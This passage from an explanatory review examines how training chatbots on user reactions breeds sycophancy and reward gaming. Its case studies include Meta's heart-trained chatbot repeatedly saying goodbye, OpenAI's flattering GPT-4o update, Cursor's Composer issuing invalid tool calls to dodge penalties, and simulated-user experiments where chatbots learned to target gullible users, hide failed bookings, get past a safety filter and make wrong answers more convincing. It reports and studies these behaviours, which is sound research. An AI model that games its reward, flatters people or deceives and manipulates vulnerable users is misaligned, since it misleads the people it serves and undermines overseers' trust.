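where the covariance and the average cover the answers the model would give before this training. Sycophancy grows if the covariance is positive. Under weak optimisation, this simply means that agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can reverse the result, much as the rare bad answer did above.

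The effect also depends on how often the model agreed with users before training. Suppose every agreeing answer gets 0.1 more reward than every correcting one and β is 0.1, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7. A model that agreed 30% of the time will then agree 54% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 2.7%. A model that already reliably corrects users with the right answer is therefore much safer.

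Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers earn more on average than correcting answers when the log-odds of raters choosing them, averaged over all pairings of the two, are positive. This average can be negative even if raters favour the agreeing answer in most pairings. Suppose they choose it 55% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairings, but only 5% of the time in the rest, where it is dangerously wrong. The average is then about −0.11, so correcting answers earn more.

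To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ sampling made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

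This is good evidence that the reward gap predicts the direction of change. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the experiment started from finished reward models and didn't vary the human labels. The researchers also instructed a model to agree or disagree, so its answers may differ from those it would give without that instruction.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training will produce more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone with a mistaken belief may prefer the answer that agrees with it, while an independent rater is less likely to hold the same belief. They haven't tested this, but users who tap a heart or a thumb under a chatbot's answer are usually rating a reply to their own prompt.

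## What happened when chatbots were trained on users' reactions?

Meta and OpenAI have both trained chatbots on reactions tapped by the users who wrote the prompts, the situation in which Shapira and colleagues expect the most sycophancy. Neither company compared these users with independent raters, so their results don't test that conjecture, but they do show what happened in live products once users' reactions became part of the reward.

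### Hearts as a training signal

Meta AI chatbot users can press and hold a message to give it a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned these hearts into a reward because paid annotators follow written guidelines and may not want what everyday users want.

The researchers looked for a reaction that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to lasting satisfaction. To check the link, they tested whether people's reactions on their first day predicted whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for how many prompts and images they had requested that first day. People whose rate of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The same difference in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in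 the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds.

This supports hearts less than it seems to. People who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often, so an answer that earns a heart doesn't necessarily bring anyone back. Ten percentage points is also 100 times the average heart rate of 0.1%, and the most successful model in the study raised the rate by only 0.028 points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, and the relationship held for such small changes, an increase of that size would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

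For the reward model, Han and colleagues took a million chatbot messages along with the conversations that led to them, and oversampled hearts so that they made up 10% of the examples. They then trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 model to estimate the probability $p$ that a message would receive a heart. The loss, called binary cross-entropy, is

$$L = \begin{cases} -\ln p & \text{if the user left a heart} \\ -\ln(1-p) & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

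If the model predicts 0.2, the loss is 1.61 when the user left a heart and 0.22 when they didn't.

This loss treats every missing heart as a negative, although users leave no heart on 999 of every 1,000 messages, whether the messages are good or bad. The reward model therefore learns which messages people tap the heart on rather than which ones they like. Hearts were most common in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, and it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones.

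It predicted hearts well, however. A randomly chosen message with a heart outscored a randomly chosen message without one 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also scored ten earlier chatbot models on the same 10,000 prompts and compared each model's average score with the change in how often users gave hearts when Meta tried that model on real users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would make the score useful for screening a new model before release. Meta hadn't optimised any of the ten for hearts, so the correlation couldn't show whether the score would stay reliable once models were trained to raise it.

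### More hearts, less help

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model, using separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. At each step, the model wrote four answers per prompt and learned from the one that scored best, with a KL penalty to limit how far it moved. Training ran for roughly 10,000 steps. All three versions used the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) and differed only in the weight on hearts. Meta randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version received at least a million prompts.

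| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts per message | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Per million prompts, the baseline earned about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. Han and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 0.7% to 19% for the moderate version's increase and 19% to 37% for the aggressive version's. But these intervals treat every prompt as independent, whereas Meta randomised users, and one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. If this clustering raised the variance of the difference by just 17%, the moderate result would no longer be statistically significant. The aggressive result is much more secure, because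 the variance would have to be about nine times larger for it to lose significance.

Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Percentages mean little for Bradley-Terry scores, since adding 10 to each score would shrink the larger loss to about 2% without changing the predicted preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that its answer would beat the baseline's about 44% of the time, and the moderate version's would do so about 48% of the time. These are a reward model's estimates, since nobody asked people to compare the versions for helpfulness, but they don't fit well with Han and colleagues' summary that the training maintained helpfulness.

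The clearest change was in tone. The heart-trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while average length changed by no more than 2%, so the padding that often results from human feedback can't explain the extra hearts. Hearts rose most in role play, relationship support and casual chat. (These averages can't show whether the chatbot learned to treat easily influenced users differently, a question that researchers have explored with simulated users.)

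### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so it may be for the whole exchange. But the reward model treats it as a rating of the last message, so training makes farewells more likely.

Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a user greeted the chatbot, which replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye after each message.

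The word "bye" accounts for little of the 28% increase in hearts. If the extra farewells drew hearts at twice the average rate, raising the share of farewells from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. The rest must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone or other ways of closing a conversation.

Shorter conversations could also have contributed, because Meta measured hearts per message. Suppose one conversation in a hundred gets a heart and each contains ten chatbot messages, which gives one heart per thousand messages. If each conversation instead contains eight chatbot messages and the same people leave the same hearts, the rate rises by 25%, to 1.25 per thousand, even though nobody is more satisfied.

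Han and colleagues don't report how long conversations lasted or how many users returned under each version, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase came about this way. Counting hearts per user would have avoided the problem, since Meta had assigned users to versions at random. Ending early isn't always bad, because users who have their answer may be glad to stop, but that doesn't apply when a chatbot says goodbye to someone who has just said hello.

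This differs from the overoptimisation Gao and colleagues measured, in which the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. The average score from Meta's reward model rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and real hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The reward model overestimated the gains but ranked the versions correctly. A model that predicted hearts more accurately would still give higher scores to farewells, because users do give them more hearts. Han and colleagues suggest stronger reward models as one remedy, but these would only predict hearts better, and a response that earns a heart isn't necessarily a good answer.

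The researchers consider the moderate version a healthy compromise and saw no repeated goodbyes in it, but its use of "bye" had almost tripled. Gaming the reward may just have been harder to notice at the lower weight.

### Four biases and a failed version

A second Meta team became more cautious about user signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's goal was engagement, and it measured the breadth and depth of engagement in week-long live tests. Breadth is the average share of days on which people used the characters, and depth is how much people used them, counting only those who did.

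The main reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' comparisons. The team also trained models to predict five things users might do after a response: continue the conversation within ten minutes, leave a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down, or write feedback. In a small study, the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up largely agreed with the preference model on which version was better, so these signals contained useful information. But Nie and colleagues concluded that four biases made them unsuitable as a direct reward.

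| What happens in the data | What a reward model learns to favour |
|---|---|
| Users ignore early clarifying questions and tap thumbs-up on the final, concrete answer | Wordy answers over clarifying questions |
| Users tap thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when thanks and good wishes are common | Flattery and farewells |
| The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role play and image requests | Certain kinds of conversation, whatever the quality of the response |
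| The mood of earlier turns goes with the reaction to the latest one | Responses that follow a happy exchange |

Clarifying questions and farewells create the greatest risk of reward gaming, because the policy controls whether its answers include them. It has less control over the type of conversation and its earlier mood. The team's training compares several answers to the same fixed conversation, so a bonus for a happy history goes to all of them and largely cancels out. Such a bonus makes the reward less informative but doesn't push the policy towards any particular behaviour. A policy could still exploit a bonus for romantic role play by turning an ordinary chat flirtatious.

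Nie and colleagues give no figures for the size of these biases. The bias towards endings has the best support because Han and colleagues measured it using hearts on a different product.

Version 12, released in November 2024, made the team even warier. The preference model chose version 12's answers over the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from real users, the highest figure for any version, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. In the live test, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had raised depth by 18.2% and version 13 later raised it by 19.4%. The 95% interval for version 12's change in depth runs from about −5.6% to −0.2%, so the decline may have been tiny, but version 12 clearly did not repeat version 11's gain.

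Nie and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning that training had pushed the model towards answers the preference model couldn't judge reliably. This is plausible because version 12's win rates on user and internal prompts differed by 27 points, while the next largest gap was 11 points. Its high win rate alone isn't enough to establish overfitting, since version 14 reached 68.1% on user prompts and depth still rose by 11.2%. One failed version is also too few to tell how well such a gap predicts failure.

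They also mention excessive emoji, but the figures in their appendix make this a poor explanation. Emoji appeared in 16.7% of version 12's responses, compared with 15.9% for version 11 and 20.2% for version 10, and engagement rose with both earlier versions.

It is unclear whether version 12 was trained on users' reactions. Nie and colleagues cite its failure as a reason for keeping user signals out of direct reinforcement learning, which suggests that its reward included them. But they don't list the reward's components, and the 70.7% comes from the model of annotators' preferences, not from a model of thumbs or hearts. The episode is therefore reasonable evidence that optimizing too hard against a reward model can stall engagement, but weak evidence against training on thumbs in particular.

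Nie and colleagues now use predicted thumbs-ups and predicted continuations only to help rank candidate answers. Models write several answers to a real prompt, and the next version is trained to imitate the one that scores best. This still favours whatever users reward. Han and colleagues also picked the best of a few answers, and their model still learned to say goodbye. The results probably differ because Han and colleagues applied more pressure. They repeated the selection over thousands of steps and gave hearts their own reward, while Nie and colleagues rebuild their set of chosen answers once per version and use the signals alongside the preference score.

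Some unwanted behaviour may not come from the reward. Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the text the reward model scored, yet the average number of emoji per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, since the reward model might have favoured bubbly wording that tends to come with emoji. If they are right, copying would help explain the repeated goodbyes on Meta AI, because each goodbye became part of the conversation the chatbot was continuing.

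### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's experience drew far more public attention. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The company admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two post-mortems, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

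The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training in more detail. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It still considers thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

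A small change in weights can be enough to reverse which answer wins. Suppose the primary reward favours a candid answer by 0.3 and the thumbs reward favours a flattering one by 0.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.14. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and training starts to push the other way. (These figures are invented, as OpenAI hasn't given the real weights in either post-mortem.)

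For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that teams examining the update reached a similar conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

Those exchanges may have influenced the model through more than thumbs ratings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o updates on their choices. To isolate the effect of thumbs ratings, OpenAI would have to compare the April model with one trained identically except for the thumbs reward. Neither post-mortem includes such a comparison, and OpenAI called its explanation in the second an early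 assessment.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the live test preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

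OpenAI's live test was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' approval. The company's live tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. If training on approval had taught the model to flatter people, the flattery would also have improved its test results.

Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, as some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. OpenAI trusted the users' positive signals over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

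The daily return figures also weaken Meta's case for hearts. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they predicted who would come back, but retention can show only that people want more of something, not that it is good for them. People came back more often to a model that flattered them, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also said they were more likely to reuse the sycophantic model.

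Some users complained publicly almost as soon as the update reached everyone. One had jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. It isn't clear why the live test missed this reaction. Users may enjoy flattery at first but find it irritating after many answers, which would fit OpenAI's admission that it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Alternatively, the people who complained may have been unlike typical users, who may have kept enjoying the praise.

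### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI returned to a version from late March. That was an incomplete solution, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among them. The company also promised to:

- give long-term satisfaction much more weight when it collects and uses feedback
- add sycophancy tests to its checks before release
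- let problems with behaviour block a launch even when the live test looks good
- value hands-on testing more, and consider an extra trial with volunteers.

More recently, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. It also mentions independent studies that found improvements in later models. None of this shows how much of the progress came from changing how thumbs ratings were used, or whether OpenAI still uses them as a reward.

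GPT-5 was less validating, and some users found it cold. After a backlash, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, then retired it on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

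Such goals can reintroduce the bias even if a company removes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from training. OpenAI made many candidates for the April update, narrowed them down to a handful, and tested those on users. Releasing the candidate that users like most is a form of best-of-n sampling, applied to whole models instead of single answers. It pushes models in the same direction as training on the ratings does, but more weakly because there are few candidates.

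### Developers' practice in 2026

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, wrote in their January 2026 study of Claude conversations that human feedback still plays a central role after a model's initial training, although developers now add synthetic data generated from written principles. They also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On synthetic prompts, it sometimes preferred the answer more likely to undermine a user's judgement. Replacing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with a broader standard therefore doesn't reliably prevent this.

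Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has gone much further than Meta's character team. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on live users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. According to Daily Dose of DS, which dates the announcement to March 2026, these responses include whether the user kept a suggested edit and whether they sent a dissatisfied follow-up. In a live test, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

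Composer also learned two ways to game the reward. It reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

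For Meta's characters, by contrast, the thumbs reward discouraged clarifying questions because users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a turn without a finished answer. Cursor's reward encouraged these questions because such a turn avoided a penalty.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is riskier in live training but also more likely to be noticed, because people who are trying to get work done can tell when the model fails. They write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. That condition is much easier to meet in programming, where bad code often breaks and the user deletes it, than in personal advice, where someone who likes a flattering answer about a quarrel may never find out that the advice was bad.

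Cursor expects that its agents will work on longer tasks, and that users will therefore give feedback less often but on a finished result instead of a single edit. A general chatbot can't easily collect feedback on the results of personal advice, because they come days later in the user's conversation with someone else.

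## Do models learn to mislead raters or single out the easily influenced?

Anyone who read the conversations could see the habits that chatbots picked up from live users, such as the farewells that users answered with hearts. In controlled experiments, researchers have looked for two kinds of gaming that are harder to spot. A model might treat easily influenced users differently from everyone else, or it might make its wrong answers harder to recognise.

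### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that had already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The software labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad, to imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training made the good answers more likely and the bad ones less likely, and the cycle then began again with the new version. (The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits thumbs data because it doesn't need pairs of answers to the same prompt.)

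The researchers chose four settings in which they expected problems.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
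| Advice on a risky action | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging them to gamble, so the researchers then made most of the simulated therapy users give such answers low ratings. Notes about each user, like those in a chatbot's memory, described some as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the chatbot learned to give it to them while advising the others appropriately.

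A hypothetical example shows why so few users can matter. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 3, while the others rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone sound advice earns an average rating of 7.90, and giving everyone encouragement earns 2.14. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest sound advice earns 8.02, the highest average available to a chatbot that can recognise them. A developer would hardly notice the difference of 0.12 points between this and sound advice for everyone.

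The chatbot could learn to target susceptible users without seeing the word "gullible". In one follow-up experiment, the susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target users by favourite colour. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot could identify susceptible users only from the rest of the conversation. It gave harmful responses in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

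Half the users in these follow-ups were susceptible, which made guessing far less risky. With the invented ratings above, encouragement raises the expected rating only if a user is more likely than not to be susceptible. If 2% of users are susceptible, a clue would have to be 49 times as common among them as among the others to make the odds even. A note in the chatbot's memory might be that informative, but a few ambiguous messages probably wouldn't be.

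### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues added examples from two public safety datasets to the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In the therapy setting, the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but the chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

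Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original, probably because the test questions didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but didn't make the chatbot much safer in the therapy setting, so a developer who relied on the scores could wrongly conclude that the safeguard had worked.

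### What simulated users can show

The simulated users behaved as the researchers had instructed. The booking tool consistently failed, and users who took the risky action had a good experience. The results therefore can't show how many real people would reward a model for such behaviour, and Williams and colleagues claim only that it can emerge in plausible settings.

The experiments support well the claim that if some users reward harmful answers and the chatbot can recognise them, training will teach the chatbot to find and exploit them. The argument also depends on whether enough such people exist among real users and can be recognised from their conversations. Anthropic's finding that Claude users gave higher ratings to conversations that could weaken their judgement makes it plausible that such users exist, but it doesn't show that a chatbot could identify them in advance.

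Simulated users may also be more uniform than real ones. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) reports that current simulators have difficulty reproducing the diverse behaviour of real users. If real susceptible users are less consistent than simulated ones, they will be harder to target. A chatbot might also exploit a quirk of the simulator that has no effect on people, but people may have weaknesses that the simulator lacks.

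Some researchers now train models on simulated reactions, so the reward comes from the simulator. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes guiding training with a model that predicts users' engagement from their past behaviour. The predictions improved as the history grew from 10 to 150 entries. A policy trained this way could learn to exploit weaknesses in the simulator even if no real user shared them.

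### Wrong answers that people approved

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested with real people whether ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid participants with relevant experience had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

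The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning on 250 questions per task. For the reading task, they used two reward models, a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena and a specific one based on earlier judgements of such arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for a problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

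| | Reading, general reward | Reading, specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase. Carelessness doesn't explain it either, because evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers. The programming result is the least certain because it comes from only ten people (p = 0.049).

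After training, the reading model's invented evidence was more believable and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easier to find.

The models learned to score well with a reward model or to pass two simple tests, and what they learned also misled people. Their training did not use the evaluators' judgements.

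### The dispute over the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this result may come from faults in the set-up. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll co-led the study with simulated users. But they dispute the claim that Wen and colleagues observed models learning to mislead under standard training.

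The critics examined the code and found that it cut the passages to a small fraction of their length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage. Because the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, training could reward little except a convincing argument. In the critics' reruns of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

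Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, so access to the full passage made a large difference. Even with the shortened passages, though, the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

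Wen and colleagues told the critics that they left the information out deliberately, since human evaluators also work with limited information. That is true of many rating jobs, but their paper doesn't mention it and presents the training as standard. Others have taken it that way. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for example, treats the study as a real-world demonstration of a flaw in standard RLHF pipelines. The study is better evidence for a narrower claim, that training makes models more persuasive when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

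The critics didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining mistakes were more convincing. Even if people's approval of wrong answers still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would fall from about 24% to 20%, because the model would make far fewer mistakes. Users would then be misled less often but would be less likely to notice any given mistake.

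The programming result is still unresolved. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics didn't retrain that model.

### Newer models

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Google. They gave each model a hidden instruction from a business to promote an option it wouldn't otherwise have recommended, and did not train the models on feedback. Customers' messages came in matched pairs, such as one saying money was extremely tight and one saying it was not an issue. A model counted as targeting the vulnerability if the instruction made it use the first statement as sales pressure more than the second.

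Fourteen models promoted the hidden goal, while the exception, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve of the fourteen used customers' distress or financial strain to promote it. Among the nine open models, the goal raised the rate of such pressure by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't. But the models put less of this pressure on customers who said they knew little than on those who claimed some knowledge, perhaps because "you know how this works" is itself a useful sales line.

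Newer models can therefore tailor pressure to a person's circumstances when a business gives them a reason to, but the experiment doesn't show that they would learn to do so from ratings. Nor does GPT-6.1-sol's restraint show that it would resist such training, since Williams and colleagues' chatbot also showed almost no bad behaviour in most settings before training.

Real users may not penalise this behaviour. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective made people's odds of choosing the worse option five to eight times as high. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

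### Changing the rater

A chatbot that invents a statistic exploits a user who can't check it, but doesn't necessarily change what the user values. A chatbot could also change the user over many turns, for example by persuading him that his friends are against him, so that he later welcomes advice he would once have rejected. Williams and colleagues call what they observed "feedback gaming" and reserve the term "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes. Their main experiments involved only one or two turns. They also tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training was unstable and didn't make the chatbot significantly more harmful.

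Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain when changing the user would pay. They write $\theta$ for everything about a person that affects their ratings, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. If people rate each step as it happens, the system maximises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t)$$

where $R_{\theta_t}$ is the rating the person would give in their state of mind at step $t$, $s_t$ is the situation, and $a_t$ is the system's action. (This is a slightly simplified form.) $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps whose ratings count. The system's actions can change $\theta$, and so change how the person rates later steps.

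In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates the first one he sees −100. It turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that maximises the total over three or more steps gains by converting him. Carroll and colleagues say TAMER implicitly uses an objective of this kind. GUIDE fits the description more closely, since TAMER's original agent didn't plan ahead.

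A short horizon weakens the incentive because the system has less time to make up for the first bad rating and can't learn forms of influence that take more steps than the horizon allows. But people often rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. If Bob gave his rating after the first theory had convinced him, it would earn +100 immediately. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF for language models to this case, because raters judge the output in retrospect.

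A short horizon can also hide later harm. In another of their examples, clickbait gets more engagement now but makes users trust later recommendations less. A system optimized only for the next click will show clickbait, while one with a longer horizon will avoid it. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes including measures of users' long-term outcomes in the reward. This could expose such harm, but by Carroll and colleagues' argument it could also create an incentive for slow persuasion that improves those measures.

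Developers can select for longer-term effects on users without changing how they train the model. When Meta compared versions of its AI characters by engagement over a week, it could have favoured a version that made people more eager to return, even if training had scored each answer separately.

Judging a system by the user's original preferences doesn't fully solve the problem, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. Such a system would aim to preserve Bob's first opinions even if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

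In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study from Google DeepMind, 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how they interacted with the models came mainly from repeated exposure, not from personalisation. To show that a trained policy changes its users, researchers therefore need a comparison group that talks to an untrained policy for just as long.

### Strategy or selection?

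A model can mislead people without planning to, because training reinforces whatever earned high ratings. It misleads strategically only if it predicts how an answer will affect the rater and chooses the answer for that reason. Such a model should change its behaviour without further training if it finds out that the effect has changed.

Researchers could test this with the chatbot that targeted users who liked red. They could tell it that one user likes red but always gives low ratings to advice that encourages gambling, and that another likes blue but always gives such advice high ratings.

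| User | If training selected a habit | If the model seeks high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Likes red, penalises encouragement | Encourages gambling | Gives sound advice |
| Likes blue, rewards encouragement | Gives sound advice | Encourages gambling |

Researchers would need to run the same test on the original chatbot, since any model might adapt to information about a user. The evidence would be stronger if they found the internal activity that represents the user's expected reaction, altered it, and saw the advice change accordingly.

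None of the training experiments described here meets that standard. When Williams and colleagues let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. The researchers don't treat this as proof of intent, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

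Other results look strategic but have simpler explanations. The booking chatbot seemed to evade the filter by discouraging users from booking, but the filter was active during training, so training reinforced whatever got past it. Wen and colleagues suggest that their programming model may have learned to predict evaluators' tests. But the reward required programs to pass simple tests, and the evaluators also wrote simple tests, so the model needn't have predicted what the evaluators would write.

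The distinction matters for safety testing because developers may find a habit tied to particular cues by checking answers to the kinds of conversation used in training, whereas a model with a strategy could adapt to new raters and safeguards. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, harmful behaviour often spread from one setting to another, but this doesn't prove the chatbot had a strategy. The same thing could happen if it had learned a broad habit of telling users what they wanted to hear.

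## Which ways of collecting ratings reduce the bias?

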